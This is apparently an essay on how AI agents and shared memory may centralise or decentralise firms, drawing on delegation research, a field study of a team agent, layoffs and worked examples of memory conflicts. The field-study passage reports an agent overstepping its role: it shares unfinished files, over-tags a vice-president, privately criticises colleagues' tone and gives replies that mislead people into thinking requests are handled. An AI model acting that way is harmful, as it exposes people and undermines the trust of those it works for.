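| Learning becomes cheaper | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Asking becomes cheaper | 0.40 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Both become cheaper | 0.20 | 0.25 | 16% |

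Workers make more decisions themselves when learning takes less effort, and refer more of them to managers when asking takes less effort. If the effort of both falls by half, the division of decisions stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the two.

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory by combining survey data on who made decisions in American and European manufacturing firms with data on the software those firms used. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and sales in firms that used ERP. Production workers had more autonomy, and their managers supervised more people, in firms that used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both plant managers and production workers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, which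 make communication easier.

Firms that already delegate a lot might be more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at differences in software use that were due to outside factors, such as national regulation of telecommunications costs and a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor started. This strengthened the results and is fairly good evidence that the technologies themselves had an effect, although distance from Walldorf may also affect firms in other ways.

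Shared agent memory resembles both technologies. Dorsey and Botha expect it to work like ERP, giving people close to the customer what they need to act on their own. A consultant quoted in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune report, expects the opposite, saying that, thanks to AI, "CEOs know things as fast as anyone in the team". Chief executives with that information can make detailed decisions themselves instead of leaving them to staff.

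Agents add a further reason to expect centralisation. With an intranet, headquarters still had to answer each question. With shared memory, a manager can write "no set-up fees" once, and every agent that reads the entry may apply it from then on. Central control therefore takes very little effort wherever a general rule is enough. The person on the spot is better placed to handle unusual local problems, provided that person can read the store. A firm that lets warehouse staff see all delivery records will probably get an effect closer to that of ERP, while one that lets only senior managers search them should expect the effect of an intranet. No study has yet measured which effect is stronger.

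### An agent in more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when an agent takes over some of the routing. The study covers an agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its teams. The agent had its own account and a separate memory for each team. It read the team's chats and documents, answered questions, filed bug reports, arranged meetings and contacted people on its own initiative. People and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages over five months.

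In June and July, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Eleven were software engineers, and their experience with the agent ranged from one week to five months. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but other researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews.

In one case, the routing worked as Dorsey and Botha would hope. An engineer had posted a design document in a chat, where it went unnoticed for a month. When a technical lead asked about the design, the agent found the document, and the lead approved it.

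Other cases show what someone has to judge before passing information on:

- **Whether it is current.** The agent treated all files as equally valid and quoted old or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also marked differences between successive versions of documents as errors, and developers lost part of a morning dealing with its comments.
- **Whether it is ready to share.** A participant mentioned an unfinished poster in a chat, and the agent posted a link to it because the file was in the team's folder.
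- **Who needs it.** The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bug reports.

A good manager makes such judgements all the time, often without noticing. Some would be easy to add to the record, for instance by marking files as drafts. Others depend on things people say in confidence. The developers protected privacy by preventing the agent from using one-to-one conversations in the group. But one participant pointed out that a human programme manager can act on a private remark without repeating it.

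The agent's presence also affected what went into the record. One participant said colleagues moved hiring discussions to a channel the agent could not see, and another described private chats without it. A third thought the team might be using the team chat less. Some felt watched, especially after the agent privately criticised people's tone. This looks like the start of Crozier's circle, since an agent that cannot see the hiring discussions has an incomplete picture of the team. The agent's replies could also mislead colleagues, who sometimes assumed that somebody was dealing with a request for help because the agent had responded to it.

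The interviews also offer limited support for Shariff. A team administrator chose the folders the agent could read by default, and teams could list the people it could message. But one participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to direct messages, so settings meant to give people control had not worked as intended. Another compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine people, and could not tell where it had stored a request to respond less often. Whoever configured the agent influenced how the team communicated, but the study did not examine whether this changed any decisions.

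Qadri and colleagues' seventeen interviews can show what kinds of problem occur, but not how common they are. The study relied on what users reported and had no comparison teams, and staff at a technology company may be more patient with an experimental agent than most. The researchers recommend giving an agent more freedom only as it proves itself, as some teams already did. One team treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-risk tasks inside the team's own chat.

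Practitioners interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said that individual teams were responsible for particular data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. One architect said that agents create "a new silo" when they write new context on top of old. Nine of the 16 practitioners worked on automotive and other safety-critical systems, so the sample may not represent ordinary offices. Still, if nobody is responsible for the whole chain now, cutting the managers between teams is unlikely to help.

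### Fewer managers so far

Companies are cutting management layers, but the reasons are uncertain. In a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, which Goldman cites, around 41% said their company had removed layers in the previous year. The figure is a share of employees, not companies, and does not show that AI was the cause. Goldman describes AI-driven flattening as far from mainstream and concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

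Block cut about 4,000 employees, 40% of its workforce, in February 2026, Payments Dive reported. Dorsey and Botha's essay appeared weeks later, according to Munis (2026), so the cuts came before the new structure had been shown to work.

Cloudflare, an internet services company, cut roughly 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", his term for a group that includes middle managers, finance and legal staff, and internal auditors. Shariff names internal audit as one of the functions that could supervise the agents' configuration. A company that cuts internal audit while giving agents more freedom loses some of the people best able to notice a mistake.

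The main claims about agents and hierarchy are therefore still predictions. Companies that are changing their structure could test them with fairly ordinary data:

| Prediction | What a company could measure |
|---|---|
| AI can replace managers as a channel for information | Speed, errors and resignations in similar teams with and without a manager, all using the same shared memory |
| Power moves to those who configure the agents | How often the agents' settings prevail when they conflict with the wishes of the person formally in charge |
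| Shared memory moves decisions up or down | The share of purchasing and hiring decisions that front-line staff make, before and after its introduction |
| Staff keep valuable knowledge to themselves | The share of important decisions for which the record contains the real reasons |

In the meantime, conflicts over shared memory will have to be settled without such data. The three below are constructed examples with illustrative figures.

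### A manager edits the notes

The shared notes in the supplier example include an entry that deliveries must arrive before 10 a.m. because the warehouse has no staff in the afternoon. The purchasing manager, whose bonus depends on prices, deletes this entry. B then agrees to afternoon deliveries and saves $2,000 a year, but the warehouse has to pay $6,000 in overtime. The manager gains because the saving appears in her budget, but the firm as a whole is $4,000 worse off.

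Before the firm had agents, she would have had to give the instruction to people. If it had passed through three employees, each with an independent 20% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would have been about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Agents that find the requirement already gone have no reason to object. Dorsey and Botha are right that intermediaries slow instructions down, but intermediaries can also stop bad ones.

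The warehouse supervisor can *contest* the edit only if she finds out about it in time. Before deleting an entry, the software could notify whoever proposed it and wait two days, unless the change is urgent. An objection should go to someone whose budget does not benefit from the edit. People would soon stop reading the notices if every small change triggered one, so the firm should send them only for entries that bind all the agents.

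The manager can still set priorities, such as deciding that price matters more than convenient delivery times. But it is a fact that the warehouse has no afternoon staff, and she should only be able to add a signed correction to that record, not rewrite it. Keeping the reason next to the rule also helps later readers. *Two types of bureaucracy* distinguishes written procedures that help employees master their tasks from those designed to force compliance. "Before 10 a.m., because nobody can unload in the afternoon" is the first kind, because it lets a reader recognise when an exception would be harmless.

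### An employee leaves and the firm keeps the memory

The purchasing officer resigns after working with agent B for two years. B's memory contains the suppliers' terms, her corrections to its drafts and many of her negotiating habits. Keeping all of it benefits the firm and her successor, but it reduces her bargaining power even before she resigns. Suppose replacing her used to cost the firm $30,000 in mistakes and lost time, and with the memory it costs $10,000. The most the firm would pay to keep her then falls by $20,000. If she can't take a copy with her, she also has to start again with the agents at her next employer.

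She is best able to contest this before she signs her employment contract and least able once her login has stopped working. In the EU, data protection law gives her a right to a copy of her personal data. It is less clear what rights the law gives her over general lessons that agents have drawn from her work.

*AI tools should copy GitHub's identity model, not your employer's* compares two ways of handling accounts. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a person normally keeps one account for life. An employer gives that account a role and removes the role when the person leaves. With most office software, the employer creates the account and can delete it along with its history. GitHub sells the second arrangement too, because employers pay for the software and want control.

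The essay favours personal accounts for agent tools, with the firm's project records and the person's own working history in separate stores. But many entries belong in both. "Supplier X gives 5% off if we pay within ten days" reflects the officer's skill but also contains a confidential term. She could reasonably take with her the general lesson of offering faster payment in return for a discount, and leave behind the supplier's name and the figure. As with the withdrawn medical note, neither side can be certain that the other has deleted every copy.

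The firm has its own reason to offer fair terms, because staff who expect to lose everything they teach the agents may follow the maintenance workers' example from their first day.

### The vendor holds the memory

Suppose the firm's agents and their memory run on one vendor's service, and a competitor offers an equally good service for $2,000 a month less. The manager has to estimate whether switching would save money overall.

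If the firm can export only part of the memory, rebuilding the rest might cost $60,000, and switching would take 30 months to pay off. With a complete export, moving might cost $10,000 and pay off in five months. An incomplete export therefore benefits the current vendor at the expense of the firm and the competitor. Over a two-year contract, the current vendor could charge up to $2,500 a month more than its competitor before leaving became worthwhile, compared with about $417 more if the export were complete.

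A folder of text notes is easy to move. Permissions, links between entries and their sources, and the log of who changed what are harder to transfer because another vendor may store them differently. Encrypted summaries, such as those OpenAI's servers send to Codex, may be useless elsewhere. The firm doesn't need to move everything, since the suppliers' messages and the approvals matter more than the old agents' reasoning.

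Some control lies outside the firm even if it never switches. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary companies, where management sets the goals and directors provide oversight, with agent systems, where the user or provider sets the goals and the platform's creators provide oversight. If the vendor changes how its service selects or shortens memory entries, B may negotiate differently even though nobody at the firm has changed anything.

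The firm can contest the vendor's terms most effectively before it signs. It can ask for a complete export in a documented format, notice of changes to how the memory works, and deletion of its data after it leaves. It can also keep the original record on its own systems and, once a year, load an export into another service to test whether agents there can continue the work. The employees whose habits and corrections are in the memory have no contract with the vendor, so they can object only through the firm.
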